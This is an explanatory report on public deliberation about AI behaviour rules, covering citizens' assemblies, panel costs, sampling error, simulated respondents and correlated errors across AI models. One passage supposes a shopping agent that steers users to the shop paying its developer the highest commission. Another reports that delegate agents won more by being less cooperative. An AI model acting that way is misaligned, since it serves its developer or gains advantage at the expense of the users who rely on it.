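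Relying on a single source is risky because every company and ministry that uses it inherits its errors. In its report on the sixth round, the Collective Intelligence Project says 38 per cent of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives, and that this finding had held steady in every round. In its review of 2025, it gives 58 per cent, for *local* elected representatives. The word "local" may explain the gap, or one of the numbers may be wrong. Companies and ministries can check the figures against the open dataset.

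The project also uses a tool called Weval to turn public opinion into tests of AI models. In one exercise, about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives in the United States helped to produce 400 prompts and 107 criteria for political bias, with more than 70 per cent agreement across the groups on what counts as bias. Anyone with access to a model can try such prompts on it, whether or not its developer took part. This is an advantage over the Industry-Wide Forum, which has no power over companies that stay out, though a developer can still ignore a bad score. The project says its evaluations influenced the tuning and release of models in 2025, but does not name the models.

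Global Dialogues is the closest thing now operating to a standing body. Its plan for 2026 was to question some of the same people repeatedly and publish an annual index of trust in AI. By 2027, the project aims to have several governments and AI developers routinely using the results when they release, buy or oversee models, though no developer is required to do so.

### Proposals for a permanent body

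Several plans from 2026 would give the public a lasting role. The Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends that the UK government set up a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society. Landemore proposes a three-tier global consultation and, with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argues for a global assembly on the pace of AI. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies and three co-authors propose connecting community assemblies to international meetings.

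| Proposal | Who convenes it | Whom it asks | What it decides | Must developers respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing UK citizens' assembly | The UK government | A random sample that reflects the UK population | Policy recommendations | No stated duty; the advice goes to government |
| Three-tier global consultation | AI companies at first; the United Nations for the final assembly | Users of AI products, then online discussion groups, then national and global assemblies | A "constitution" of principles for AI | No court could enforce it, but refusing could cost a company its reputation or its place in joint safety research |
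| Global assembly on the pace of AI | A convener independent of AI companies and national governments | People who represent humanity's diversity | How fast the most advanced AI should develop | The case rests on assurance between rivals, not coercion |
| Citizens' Track | A coalition, with Connected by Data as interim secretariat | Community assemblies and a global citizens' deliberation | Evidence and priorities for UN and summit meetings | No; it asks the leaders of those meetings to listen and engage |

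Most of these bodies would not answer the questions that a developer faces when it writes a behaviour document. The Edinburgh assembly would advise ministers. Its members would be chosen by lottery, but the 99 people who recommended it at a one-day event were not. They were stakeholders from government, the National Health Service (NHS), finance, academia, civic groups and the wider public. They also called for a law requiring private companies to show a public benefit before they get access to NHS Scotland data. Such a law would bind an AI company more firmly than any voluntary forum, but it would not cover how an agent should treat its user. A UK assembly could also consider that question if the government included it in the remit, but ministers would then need a way to pass the answer to developers, most of which are based abroad.

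The case for the standing assembly concerns government decisions. The Edinburgh report cites a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, in which 60 per cent of UK adults said they lacked meaningful input into government decisions about AI. Consulting them on the Model Spec would not address that complaint.

#### The pace of AI

Landemore and Tang are concerned with the pace of AI development. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for a slowdown, but neither company can safely slow down alone, and neither can the United States or China. Landemore and Tang compare the situation to a "stag hunt", a game theory problem in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Every hunter prefers the stag and would leave only for fear that the others will leave first.

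An assembly could help give rival companies the confidence to slow down together. Suppose, for illustration, that a shared slowdown is worth 4 to a company, racing ahead is worth 3 whatever its rival does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. If p is the probability that the rival also slows down, slowing down is worth 4p on average, so the company should do it only if p is greater than 75 per cent. Landemore and Tang argue that this confidence requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Independent evaluators could provide the verification, and an assembly that belongs to no company or government is a natural candidate for the witness.

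Suppose instead that racing past a rival that has slowed down is worth 5. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, and no witness can help. Landemore and Tang argue that the real situation is of the first kind, because a temporary lead that might ruin everyone is worth less than a shared slowdown. A company or government that expects its lead to be permanent would disagree, and the assembly's usefulness depends on who is right.

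Either way, the result would not be public input on which values a behaviour document should contain. Someone can want AI to develop more slowly and still want an agent that pays bills without asking, so a company that followed the assembly's advice on pace would learn nothing about which agent to build.

#### A public constitution for AI

Landemore's three-tier plan comes much closer to what developers need, because people would say what AI should do for them and what it should never be allowed to do. In the first tier, the companies' own chatbots would interview a large share of their users and produce a draft within months. Landemore points out that Anthropic has already used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. In the second tier, people would discuss the draft with each other online. In the third, local and national assemblies, with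 referenda where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

The first tier relies on AI models to ask the questions and summarise the answers, which makes it fast but is also its main weakness. Landemore cites an Economist comparison of 25 leading models with the World Values Survey, which covers 88 countries. The models' answers often expressed more extreme values than the average respondent's, and they tended to reflect less moral diversity than exists in the world. Landemore suggests having several models debate the draft to create a record of their disagreements, but concedes that a few companies would still control all of them. The plan relies on the slower tiers to correct the draft. But the draft will shape what later participants argue about, and they may find it easier to amend a clause than to notice a missing one. Starting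 some national assemblies without showing them the draft would be a useful check.

Landemore compares the finished text to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners invoke even though no court can enforce it. This is still L1 on the Democracy Levels scale. Landemore imagines penalties for refusing to take part, such as exclusion from joint safety research or favourable chip supplies, but other companies and governments would have to impose them.

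#### Docking points and commissioned dialogues

The Citizens' Track would link local community assemblies on AI and a parallel global deliberation to "docking points", places in the official process where decision-makers hear public evidence and engage with it. The white paper appeared on 6 July 2026 as the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026). The Dialogue's next session will be in New York in May 2027. Company leaders already have a formal place in neighbouring institutions, such as the new AI for Good Global Commission, which pairs chief executives with heads of state, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

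The Citizens' Track on AI is at an early stage. Connected by Data's *Citizens' Track on AI Update* (May 2026) reports that the organisers were still drafting partnership agreements and raising money. By September they were holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. The Track's website lists 31 supporters, including universities, research institutes and campaign groups from several continents, but no major AI developer.

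Davies and colleagues aim, among other things, to align AI models with public interests, but the docking points they describe belong to governments and the UN. A developer could create its own, for example by setting a date each year to consider public findings before it revises its behaviour document, and by publishing a reply to each finding. Local assemblies would then know when to report and in what form.

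A permanent body could also commission public dialogues from local organisations instead of running assemblies itself, as in the "distributed dialogue" that Connected by Data outlined in 2024. It could serve both governments and developers, provided it kept their questions separate. It could also accept a company's question only if the company agreed to publish a reply to the findings, since the company could otherwise treat them as just more advice.

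### Which tasks suit an assembly

A common argument is that a permanent assembly should do only some of the jobs it could do in AI governance. On this view, it should state values in advance, including how much risk people will accept, and later review whether institutions acted properly. It should not diagnose technical failures, because that takes speed and specialist knowledge and may involve information that is dangerous to spread. It also should not choose the response to an emergency as it unfolds, though it can set limits on that response beforehand.

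Suppose a shopping agent starts paying a fraudulent merchant on behalf of thousands of users. While engineers look for the cause, the company must decide whether to block all the agent's payments, which would stop the fraud but also users' rent payments. An assembly could have settled much of that decision the year before. It might have allowed a total block for up to twelve hours, after which the company must restore rent and medicine payments for any account not affected by the fraud. A later panel could check whether the company kept to those limits.

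The division works well here because the conflict between stopping fraud and paying rent was foreseeable. In an emergency that nobody foresaw, the company's staff would have to weigh the values themselves. An assembly can limit the damage by making emergency powers expire, so a company that wants to continue a block must justify it to someone outside the company.

Slowness is a good reason to exclude an assembly from diagnosis and from decisions that people must take within hours, but some of what a company calls an emergency lasts for weeks. If the company wants to withdraw the agent for a month while it repairs a fault, a standing body whose members already know the subject could meet online over a weekend. Anthropic's week of interviews shows how quickly a company can collect opinions, although interviews are not deliberation.

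At the review stage, ordinary participants cannot establish the facts themselves. They would depend on whoever reads the system's records, and a company that selects the evidence can largely determine the verdict. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators continuing access similar to that of employees. Landemore and Tang object that evaluators cannot reassure a rival if the companies engage them and define the risk thresholds they apply. An assembly could help set the thresholds by saying how many wrongful payments are tolerable for the sake of faster shopping. Evaluators could then count the wrongful payments, and a new panel could judge the result.

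That panel should be newly drawn by lottery, since people who wrote a rule may be reluctant to find that the rule itself caused the harm. Reviewers who know that a decision ended badly will tend to think it was a bad decision, so they should first see only what the company knew at the time.

What counts as a failure is partly a question of values. Suppose an agent reliably picks the shop that pays its developer the highest commission. The engineers see a system that works as designed, so they report no incident. If a review can start only after a technical incident, the public will never get to consider this practice. A reviewing assembly therefore needs the power to open a case itself. None of the panels that developers now run has this power.

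Review also requires rules precise enough to test. An evaluator can test whether an agent gets approval for any payment above a limit the user has set, but nobody could show that a company had violated a finding that people are "more open" to agents with safeguards. The Industry-Wide Forum produced mostly vaguer findings of this kind, and its remit did not include checking what companies later did. A second forum could begin by asking its participants to turn the 2025 findings into precise rules and to judge how well each partner's agents already follow them.

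## What sharing saves in money and gains in sample size

Some costs of a public deliberation barely change with the number of participants. The organisers have to settle the remit, write balanced briefing materials, find experts, design the survey and analyse the answers, whether 50 people take part or 500. Other costs, such as invitations, payment, childcare and technical help, rise with each person, and every extra discussion group needs a human or automated facilitator. Translation costs rise with each new language, but one Hindi briefing serves any number of Hindi speakers.

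### What assemblies have cost

For a local assembly of about 50 people and 32 hours of meetings, Involve's *Frequently asked questions* gives an indicative budget that adds up to between £66,000 and £107,500. Involve, a British public participation charity, allows £20,000 to £30,000 of this for recruiting participants, paying them about £75 a day and covering their travel. Most of the rest goes on design, facilitation and the venue. Larger or longer assemblies cost from £150,000 to £750,000, according to Involve's *How much does a citizens’ assembly cost?*

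Participants accounted for an even smaller share of the budget in Scotland's Climate Assembly, which cost £1.97 million. The Scottish Government's *Citizens’ Assembly of Scotland costs and Ministerial Papers* (2023) puts gifts, travel and subsistence for members and conveners at £179,000, about 9 per cent of the total. The secretariat cost £894,000, and another £614,000 went on outside contracts, including recruitment and facilitation, which would have cost somewhat more with a larger assembly.

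Costs per participant vary widely. Echo Live's *Citizens' assemblies cost taxpayers over €6.8 million, new figures reveal* reports that Ireland's 99-member assembly on gender equality cost over €1.5 million, or more than €15,000 per member. A non-partisan group raised about $3 million, or roughly $5,700 per voter, for the Stanford Center for Deliberative Democracy's *America in One Room*, which brought 526 voters together in 2019.

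Official totals can also leave out a lot of work. New America's *Dollars for Democracy* (2025) reports that Fort Collins, Colorado, budgeted $150,000 for an assembly worth closer to half a million dollars when private money and volunteered staff time were included. A developer that counts only its payments to contractors will likewise underestimate the cost of its own panel.

Budgets for online deliberations are harder to find, but the Citizens' Assembly of Scotland moved online partway through because of the pandemic. It had a budget of £1.37 million for six in-person meetings, held four before the move, and spent £938,000 in total. The Scottish Government's *Citizens' Assembly of Scotland* attributes the saving of almost a third mainly to the move online.

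### A worked example

Suppose k developers each run a panel of n participants, with a fixed cost F per panel and a cost v per participant. The separate panels cost k(F + nv) in total. One shared panel of the same size costs F + nv + kt, where t is what each developer spends on tailoring the results to its own products and behaviour document.

Suppose six developers each want a panel with a fixed cost of $300,000 and 500 participants at $400 each. Separate panels would cost $500,000 each, or $3 million in total. One shared panel would cost $500,000 plus $50,000 per developer for tailoring, or $800,000.

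The table replaces the invented $500,000 with real budgets. It still assumes six developers and puts tailoring at $50,000 or £40,000 for each. Petaluma, a city in California, held a five-weekend assembly on land use that cost $450,000, according to New America.

| Basis for one panel | Six separate panels | One shared panel | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration, $500,000 | $3.0 million | $0.8 million | 73% |
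| Petaluma, $450,000 | $2.7 million | $0.75 million | 72% |
| Scotland's Climate Assembly, £1.97 million | £11.8 million | £2.2 million | 81% |
| Involve's local assembly, about £87,000 | £0.52 million | £0.33 million | 37% |

Sharing saves proportionally less on a cheap panel, because tailoring then makes up most of the shared bill.

The saving also depends on how many questions the developers have in common. Suppose only half are common, and each developer still runs its own panel for the rest. If a half-length agenda halved every cost, the total would be $1.9 million, still well below the $3 million the developers would spend without sharing. But organisers must still recruit a sample and design a process for a shorter agenda. If only the cost per participant halves, the six private panels cost $2.4 million and the shared one $700,000, for a total of $3.1 million, slightly more than without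 sharing.

A better design would recruit 3,000 people once. Everyone would discuss the common questions, then split into six groups of 500, each taking one developer's questions. With the same inputs, this would cost $2.1 million, including an extra $50,000 per developer to write its private briefing. It would also give the common questions six times as many participants.

In the basic example, sharing saves each of the six developers about $367,000, which for the largest developers is trivial next to the cost of training a leading model. Saving money is a much stronger reason to share for small companies, charities and public bodies.

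### What a larger sample buys

A survey's margin of error, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, is at most

1.96 × √(0.25/n)

for a random sample of n people. It is about 4.4 percentage points for 500 people and 1.8 for 3,000. Six times the sample makes the estimate only about two and a half times as precise.

A shared panel of 500 is no more precise than any one of the panels it replaces. The developers gain precision only if they spend some of the saving on more participants. In the example, a shared panel of 3,000 costs $1.8 million, which gives them six times the sample and still saves $1.2 million. Six separate panels also contain 3,000 people in total, but the developers can combine the answers only if the panels' questions match.

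The extra people are most useful for studying small groups. If one person in twenty has a disability that makes confirmation screens difficult, a panel of 500 will include about 25 such people, and the margin of error for their answers will be nearly 20 points. A panel of 3,000 will include about 150, with a margin of 8 points.

These margins hold only if participants' answers are independent, but people who spend an afternoon in the same discussion group influence one another. In groups of ten, even a correlation of 0.05 between members' answers makes 3,000 people about as informative as 2,070 independent ones, which raises the margin to 2.2 points.

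A larger sample doesn't correct the bias from a slanted question, and it makes the biased result look more certain. Suppose half the public wants an agent to ask before every payment, but adding "to protect you from fraud" to the survey question raises support to 60 per cent. The estimated range would be about 56 to 64 per cent with a panel of 500, and 58 to 62 per cent with a panel of 3,000. Both ranges exclude the true figure of 50 per cent.

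A large panel can help to *detect* the slant, if somebody suspects the wording and writes an alternative, and the organisers give that version to a random half of the participants. With 1,500 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference between them is under 4 points, so a ten-point gap is obvious. With 250 in each half, the margin is almost 9 points, so the same gap is only just distinguishable from chance.

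### Negotiation and delay

Partners in a shared exercise must agree on who pays, what to ask and when to start. The neighbouring Canadian municipalities of Victoria and Saanich took years to agree on these points for an assembly on whether to merge. In January 2018 both councils asked the provincial government to fund it. The minister instead pointed to an earlier assembly elsewhere, where three parties had split the C$145,000 cost equally. One Saanich councillor considered the motion to have failed unless the province paid the full cost, according to Saanich Voice Online's *The Tab for the Citizens’ Assembly* (2018).

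Voters in Saanich and Victoria approved spending of up to C$250,000 each (District of Saanich, 2026). Saanich approved the terms of reference in January 2020 and Victoria in March 2021, and all three governments settled the funding in March 2022 (City of Victoria, *Victoria-Saanich Citizens' Assembly*). The assembly first met in September 2024 and reported in July 2025 (District of Saanich, *MASS LBP has published the final report from the Victoria-Saanich Citizens’ Assembly*, 2025).

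Two and a half years passed between the funding agreement and the first meeting, partly because of the pandemic. That is almost as long as OpenAI's Model Spec has existed. Companies can move faster than councils, and the Industry-Wide Forum shows that six of them can reach agreement. But a forum that takes even one year to arrange may ask participants about a product its partners have already replaced.

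Negotiation also affects what the partners ask. If each of six companies objects to one proposed question in five, and their objections are unrelated, only about 26 per cent of the questions will be acceptable to all six. Those questions will tend to be broad and unlikely to embarrass anyone. The partners can avoid this by letting an independent convener choose the questions, if they are willing to fund an exercise they don't control.

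### Free-riding and small developers

Companies that stayed out of the Industry-Wide Forum can still use the findings that the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab publishes. Suppose six developers split a $500,000 exercise, at about $83,000 each, and the findings are worth $200,000 to each of them. A developer that pays its share gains about $117,000, and one that waits for the others to pay gains the full $200,000, but the exercise won't take place if they all wait.

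Keeping the findings secret would give companies a reason to pay, but it would be wasteful because sharing them with another reader costs nothing. It would also prevent outsiders from checking what the public had asked for. A convener could instead sell early access or private questions like those in the 3,000-person design. It could also offer paying members a say over the common agenda, which would probably be the most attractive option to them but also the most damaging to the exercise.

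The main attraction for a small developer is free use of the results. A company with ten employees that makes a shopping agent will not spend $500,000 on a panel, and may not be able to afford even a one-sixth share of the $800,000 shared exercise, about $133,000. But it could read and adapt the published findings for a few days' wages. The larger partners would lose very little by not charging it, because it would not have paid anyway.

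Small developers would still depend on questions that other people chose. A company that makes an agent for blind users needs to know how often those users want confirmation, and a forum designed around mass-market products may not include that question. The convener could reserve a few questions for developers that cannot pay, at almost no extra cost once the participants are there.

### Whether automated moderation makes separate panels cheap

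Online platforms remove the cost of travel, hotels, catering and venues, and automated moderation saves the facilitators' wages. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes the Stanford platform, which more than 30,000 people had used by the end of 2025. The platform makes focused two-hour sessions practical, whereas organisers of an in-person event would bundle several topics into a weekend to justify the expense. But recruitment and overall coordination remain fixed costs.

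Automated moderation saves the most money on very large events, which a shared body is more likely to run. The platform's records show that the Industry-Wide Forum used 88 room-hours, the total scheduled length of its small-group sessions. At an assumed $100 an hour, human moderators would have cost $8,800, or perhaps three times that with training and preparation, which is little compared with a fixed cost of $300,000. Meta's 2022 forum on virtual reality used 1,736 room-hours in 19 languages, which would have cost about $174,000 at the same rate.

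*Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) argues for AI-assisted deliberation and describes the cost of each additional participant as small relative to the fixed costs of traditional deliberation. If AI reduces only the cost per person, sharing remains attractive. With v at $100 instead of $400, six separate panels cost $2.1 million and a shared one $650,000. The case for sharing weakens if the fixed cost also falls. With F at $50,000, separate panels cost $600,000 in all and a shared one $400,000. Each developer then saves about $33,000, which a few rounds of legal negotiation could use up.

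Tests of the Stanford platform have gone fairly well. *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, by Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, describes a Finnish trial that randomly assigned 671 people to meet in person with human moderators, by video with human moderators, or on the platform without them. Gelauff and colleagues report that opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three formats, and that this mostly held in a later trial in Nepal, where technical conditions were harder. In *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, a study of 962 Americans in 104 groups, participants rated the platform at least as highly as human-moderated events. The platform's creators helped with much of this research, but the Finnish result is hard to dismiss because participants were randomly assigned.

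Democracy Technologies, an outside observer, sat in on Meta's 2023 forum and found that many participants did not realise they could end their 45-second turns early, so the rooms often fell silent. Some kept their cameras off and never spoke, despite repeated automatic prompts.

Other AI tools could fill gaps in the discussion. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes two randomised experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people, in which a bot introduced arguments that small groups might have missed. The range of arguments widened even when participants knew the bot was an AI. However, two of the researchers wrote the explanations beforehand, which is another fixed cost.

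Automation may also make recruitment harder. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) reports an "AI penalty" in a survey experiment that described the same tasks as done by either AI tools or human moderators. If people are less willing to join an AI-run event, organisers will have to send more invitations, and those who accept may be unusually comfortable with AI, which would seriously bias a panel on how AI should behave.

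### Simulated participants

Replacing the participants with language models would cut costs much further, and *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) reviews several encouraging early results. In one study, GPT-3 answered an American election survey in the role of particular respondents, and its answers correlated with their real ones at 0.90 to 0.94. In another, GPT-3.5's estimates of what people would pay for laptop storage and memory were 64 to 90 per cent of the true figure.

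Simulated respondents match real ones less well on the subjects that matter most for a behaviour document. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) cites a comparison in which simulated and real Americans agreed fairly well on politically neutral items, for which a developer has little need of a panel, but less on race, gender equality and identity politics.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models against real answers to an American social survey and to a values survey covering 63 countries. The models usually came close when asked for the spread of opinion in a group. For predictions about individuals, the researchers compared the models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same age, education and so on. No model beat the table on the American questions, and models that had to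 give a single answer were 14 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table on the international ones.

The models also exaggerated the differences between groups. Americans' political views explain about 1.5 per cent of the variation in their confidence in banks, but up to 67 per cent of the variation in the simulated answers. The larger models exaggerated these differences at least as much as the smallest. Describing each person to the model in more detail may not help either, since *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) finds that richer personas fail to reproduce individuals' answers. A developer that used simulations to decide whether Indians and Americans want different payment rules could easily build two versions of its agent when the two groups hardly disagree.

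Simulated people also failed to change their minds as real people did in the Korean nuclear test. They are still useful for trying out a questionnaire, because this may reveal confusing questions before anyone has paid 500 people to answer them. This lowers the cost of both separate and shared panels.

A compromise is to interview real people and have AI agents argue on their behalf. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 746 Americans try three ways of dividing a budget among AI safety priorities. On a ten-point scale, participants gave an average rating of 7.6 to personally joining a discussion with AI agents, 6.9 to sending an agent in their place, and 6.1 to being interviewed by a single AI that then wrote the policy alone.

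Such agents could make a second or third consultation very cheap, because people would not have to attend another meeting. But in nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that agents got more of what their principals wanted when told to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on one particular model. Anyone using the method would have to set fair rules for the agents, test them and watch for manipulation, and that work costs about the same for one developer as for six.

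## Which questions should have the same answer everywhere

One shared exercise is cheaper than six separate ones, but the saving is useful only if the developers should act on the same answer. On some questions, differences between products harm users or bystanders, while on others they are harmless or let people switch to another product when one developer makes a mistake.

### The case for one answer

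An agent that asks before every payment is slower than one that doesn't. Suppose six developers would all like their agents to ask, but none will go first because each expects to lose 5 per cent of its customers to faster rivals if it acts alone. If all six adopt the rule together, customers have no faster agent to move to. A common floor, meaning a minimum that every developer keeps to, removes the reward for going lower. A panel's advice can't create a floor by itself, because developers can ignore it, but it can establish what the floor should be, so that outsiders notice when a developer goes below it.

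Users benefit from predictability. Someone who uses one agent at work and another at home will make mistakes if only one of them pauses before paying. But most of this benefit requires only that agents offer the same settings, not that they follow the same rule. If every agent offered the setting "ask me above this amount" in the same words, a user could decide on $50 once and choose it again on each new agent.

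Common questions also make results comparable, so a difference between Indians and Americans, or between this year and last, is more likely to reflect the people than the questionnaire. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) make a related point about hiring software in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. When every firm uses the same ranking, a bias in who gets hired can be traced to one algorithm. When firms use different rankings, the bias could come from any of them, or from the order in which the firms hire.

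A shared rule produces the same behaviour across models only if they apply it the same way. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues used AI to write more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, and gave them to 12 models from four companies (*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, 2025). The models diverged substantially on over 70,000 of them. OpenAI's models also diverged sharply from one another on many requests, although the company trains them all to follow one Model Spec. When three models judged whether replies complied with the Spec, each pair agreed only about 70 per cent of the time. The requests were difficult by design, so ordinary users would notice fewer differences. But a shared body that wants six developers' agents to behave alike should publish test cases with its rule, such as whether a subscription renewal counts as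 a new payment.

### The cost of a common mistake

An answer to a question of values can be wrong in the sense that the same people would have rejected it if the organisers had told them about an overlooked consequence. In the earlier example of six developers, each exercise has a one-in-ten chance of going wrong in this way. If the developers run six independent panels, the chance that all of them fail is one in a million. The chance that none of them fails is 0.9^6, or about 53 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for one shared body.

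The average number of developers who get a question wrong is the same with one shared panel or separate panels, so the choice depends on how the harm grows as more of them get it wrong. If one agent blocks rent payments at night, its users can switch, and its developer can see that rival agents don't have the problem. If all six agents do it, tenants have no alternative, and people may start to think agents can't avoid the fault. The sixth error therefore does more harm than the first, which favours separate panels.

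By contrast, a common answer is better suited to questions where the first error does nearly all the harm. For example, a campaign that wants to send a million deceptive letters needs only one model that will write them. With six independent panels, there is a 47 per cent chance that at least one developer mistakenly allows this, compared with 10 per cent with a shared body.

### Panels that share their mistakes

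Real panels are not independent of each other, because the same few organisations, such as Stanford's lab and the Collective Intelligence Project, keep running them.

Suppose half of the one-in-ten risk comes from something all six panels share, such as a recruitment pool with few shift workers. There is then a 5 per cent chance that this shared flaw makes every panel wrong. When it does not, each panel errs independently with probability q = 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3 per cent, which keeps its total risk at 10 per cent. The chance that no developer is wrong is therefore 0.95 × (1 − q)^6, or about 69 per cent. The same method gives the other mixed case in the table.

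| Arrangement | No developer wrong | All six wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One shared panel | 90% | 10% |
| Six panels, half of the risk in common | 69% | 5% |
| Six panels, a tenth of the risk in common | 56% | 1% |
| Six independent panels | 53% | 0.0001% |

If the panels share even a tenth of the risk, a universal mistake is 10,000 times as likely as it would be with full independence, which makes the one-in-a-million figure useless as a guide. Separate panels still help, but developers that pay for six panels and hire the same contractor for all six get much less protection than they may think.

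### What the theory of monoculture shows

Most research on algorithmic monoculture concerns firms that choose job applicants with the same software. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model two firms that each hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself, with errors independent of the other firm's, or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. The firms then choose in random order, each hiring the highest-ranked candidate still available. Under conditions that some natural models of ranking meet, there is always a level of accuracy at which both firms would rationally use the algorithm, even though the two hires would be better on average if neither did.

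When both firms use the same algorithm, the candidates don't get a second, independent assessment. Suppose the algorithm wrongly ranks a mediocre candidate second. The firm that hires second will then hire that person, when it might have spotted someone better by making its own list. If the algorithm is only slightly more accurate than the firms, losing this second opinion does more harm than the extra accuracy can make up for. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), however, bounds this loss in a similar hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare.

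This theorem doesn't apply directly to AI developers, because one developer's use of a rule doesn't stop another from using it. But the incentive still applies, since a shared exercise can be the best choice for each developer, being cheaper and probably better run, even though it leaves the group with fewer independent attempts to answer the question.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, study the harm to applicants instead. They ask how often every system fails the same person, and compare this with chance:

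H = (share of people whom every system fails) ÷ (product of the systems' failure rates)

A value of 1 means joint failures are as common as they would be if the systems failed independently. For six developers with one shared answer, the equivalent ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.000001, or 100,000.

In one experiment, the researchers trained models to predict employment, income and health insurance from US census records. In another, they used data on 1,000 German credit contracts. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on different records from the same source, although the two sets of models had almost identical overall error rates. In the census data, comparing racial groups revealed little of this, because the people the models jointly failed were scattered across the groups. The results were mixed for systems that share a large pre-trained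 model. In tests on images, systems trained from scratch had the most similar failures, the reverse of what the researchers had expected.

An evaluator of payment agents should therefore look for particular people who can't complete a purchase with *any* agent. Each agent could have a good average success rate, and similar rates for every ethnic group, while the same blind users fail with all six.

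Hedden and Raghavan think critics have exaggerated the problem. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten end up without one whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. But Hedden and Raghavan accept that this defence fails where nothing is scarce. Every film awards show can honour the same actor, so if all the juries used one ranking, fewer actors would win anything. Rules for AI agents resemble the awards because one developer's decision to accommodate blind users doesn't stop another from doing the same, so six different rules can serve more people than one.

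They also expect competition to soften the effect, since people would stop watching awards shows that always agreed. Similarly, a developer could win customers by serving people whom a common rule neglects, but only if the rule leaves room for that, for example by setting a minimum or a default instead of a detailed requirement.

Perhaps the most compelling argument for variety, in their view, is that it helps society learn which option is better. They simulate 1,000 people who arrive one at a time and choose between two options, always taking the one with the better record so far. If everyone sees the same record, an unlucky start can make them all abandon the better option for good. If separate groups see only their own records, some group is more likely to keep trying it, and society identifies the better option more often. Similarly, six developers with different payment rules would produce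 evidence about how many wrong purchases each rule prevents, whereas a single shared rule would produce no evidence about the alternatives.

Pooling the answers of several panels can combine some of the advantages of centralised and distributed bodies. In the hiring simulations, a shared ranking that averaged many firms' independent estimates did better than either separate rankings or an ordinary shared one. Six developers could run six panels and all adopt the majority's answer. If the panels' errors were independent, most of the panels would be right about 98 per cent of the time. If half the risk of error were common to all six, that would fall to about 95 per cent, and adding panels would not raise it further. On the earlier illustrative figures, the developers would pay about $3 million instead of $800,000.

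### How alike AI models are

Public input panels now rely on AI models to write sample replies, draft rules and translate discussions. If leading models have the same blind spots, panels that use different models may still miss the same things.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them.

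The same researchers had 20 models rate CVs and simulated a market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had unrelated preferences, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a model picked at random, around 20 per cent got none. Using different suppliers therefore reduced the risk of getting no interview far less than unrelated preferences would have.

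Similar results appear in other fields. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting failed because models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer.

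These figures depend heavily on what researchers count as independence. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, point out that two models may fail together simply because a question is hard. When they reanalysed the same kind of test results and allowed for each question's difficulty, much of the apparent similarity disappeared or even reversed. But researchers usually judge a question to be hard because many models fail it, so a flaw common to all models will look like a hard question. Jo and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right for the leading commercial models. Similarly, if six panels agree that an agent should ask before spending $10,000, their agreement may show only that the question was easy.

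Researchers disagree in a similar way about open-ended requests. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested more than 70 models on 100 such requests and found that different models' replies were on average 71 to 82 per cent similar in meaning. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two replies to one request will look fairly similar on this measure. Even among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent scored above 0.8, the original study's main threshold for convergence. The original study's pairs passed the threshold two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing a model's instructions reliably made its replies more varied.

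Meta's Community Alignment project comes closest to public input. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests to a chatbot, with four replies to each. The researchers selected three of the replies to express different values, such as traditional and religious or secular, and the fourth was a model's default reply. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression, and their replies matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences.

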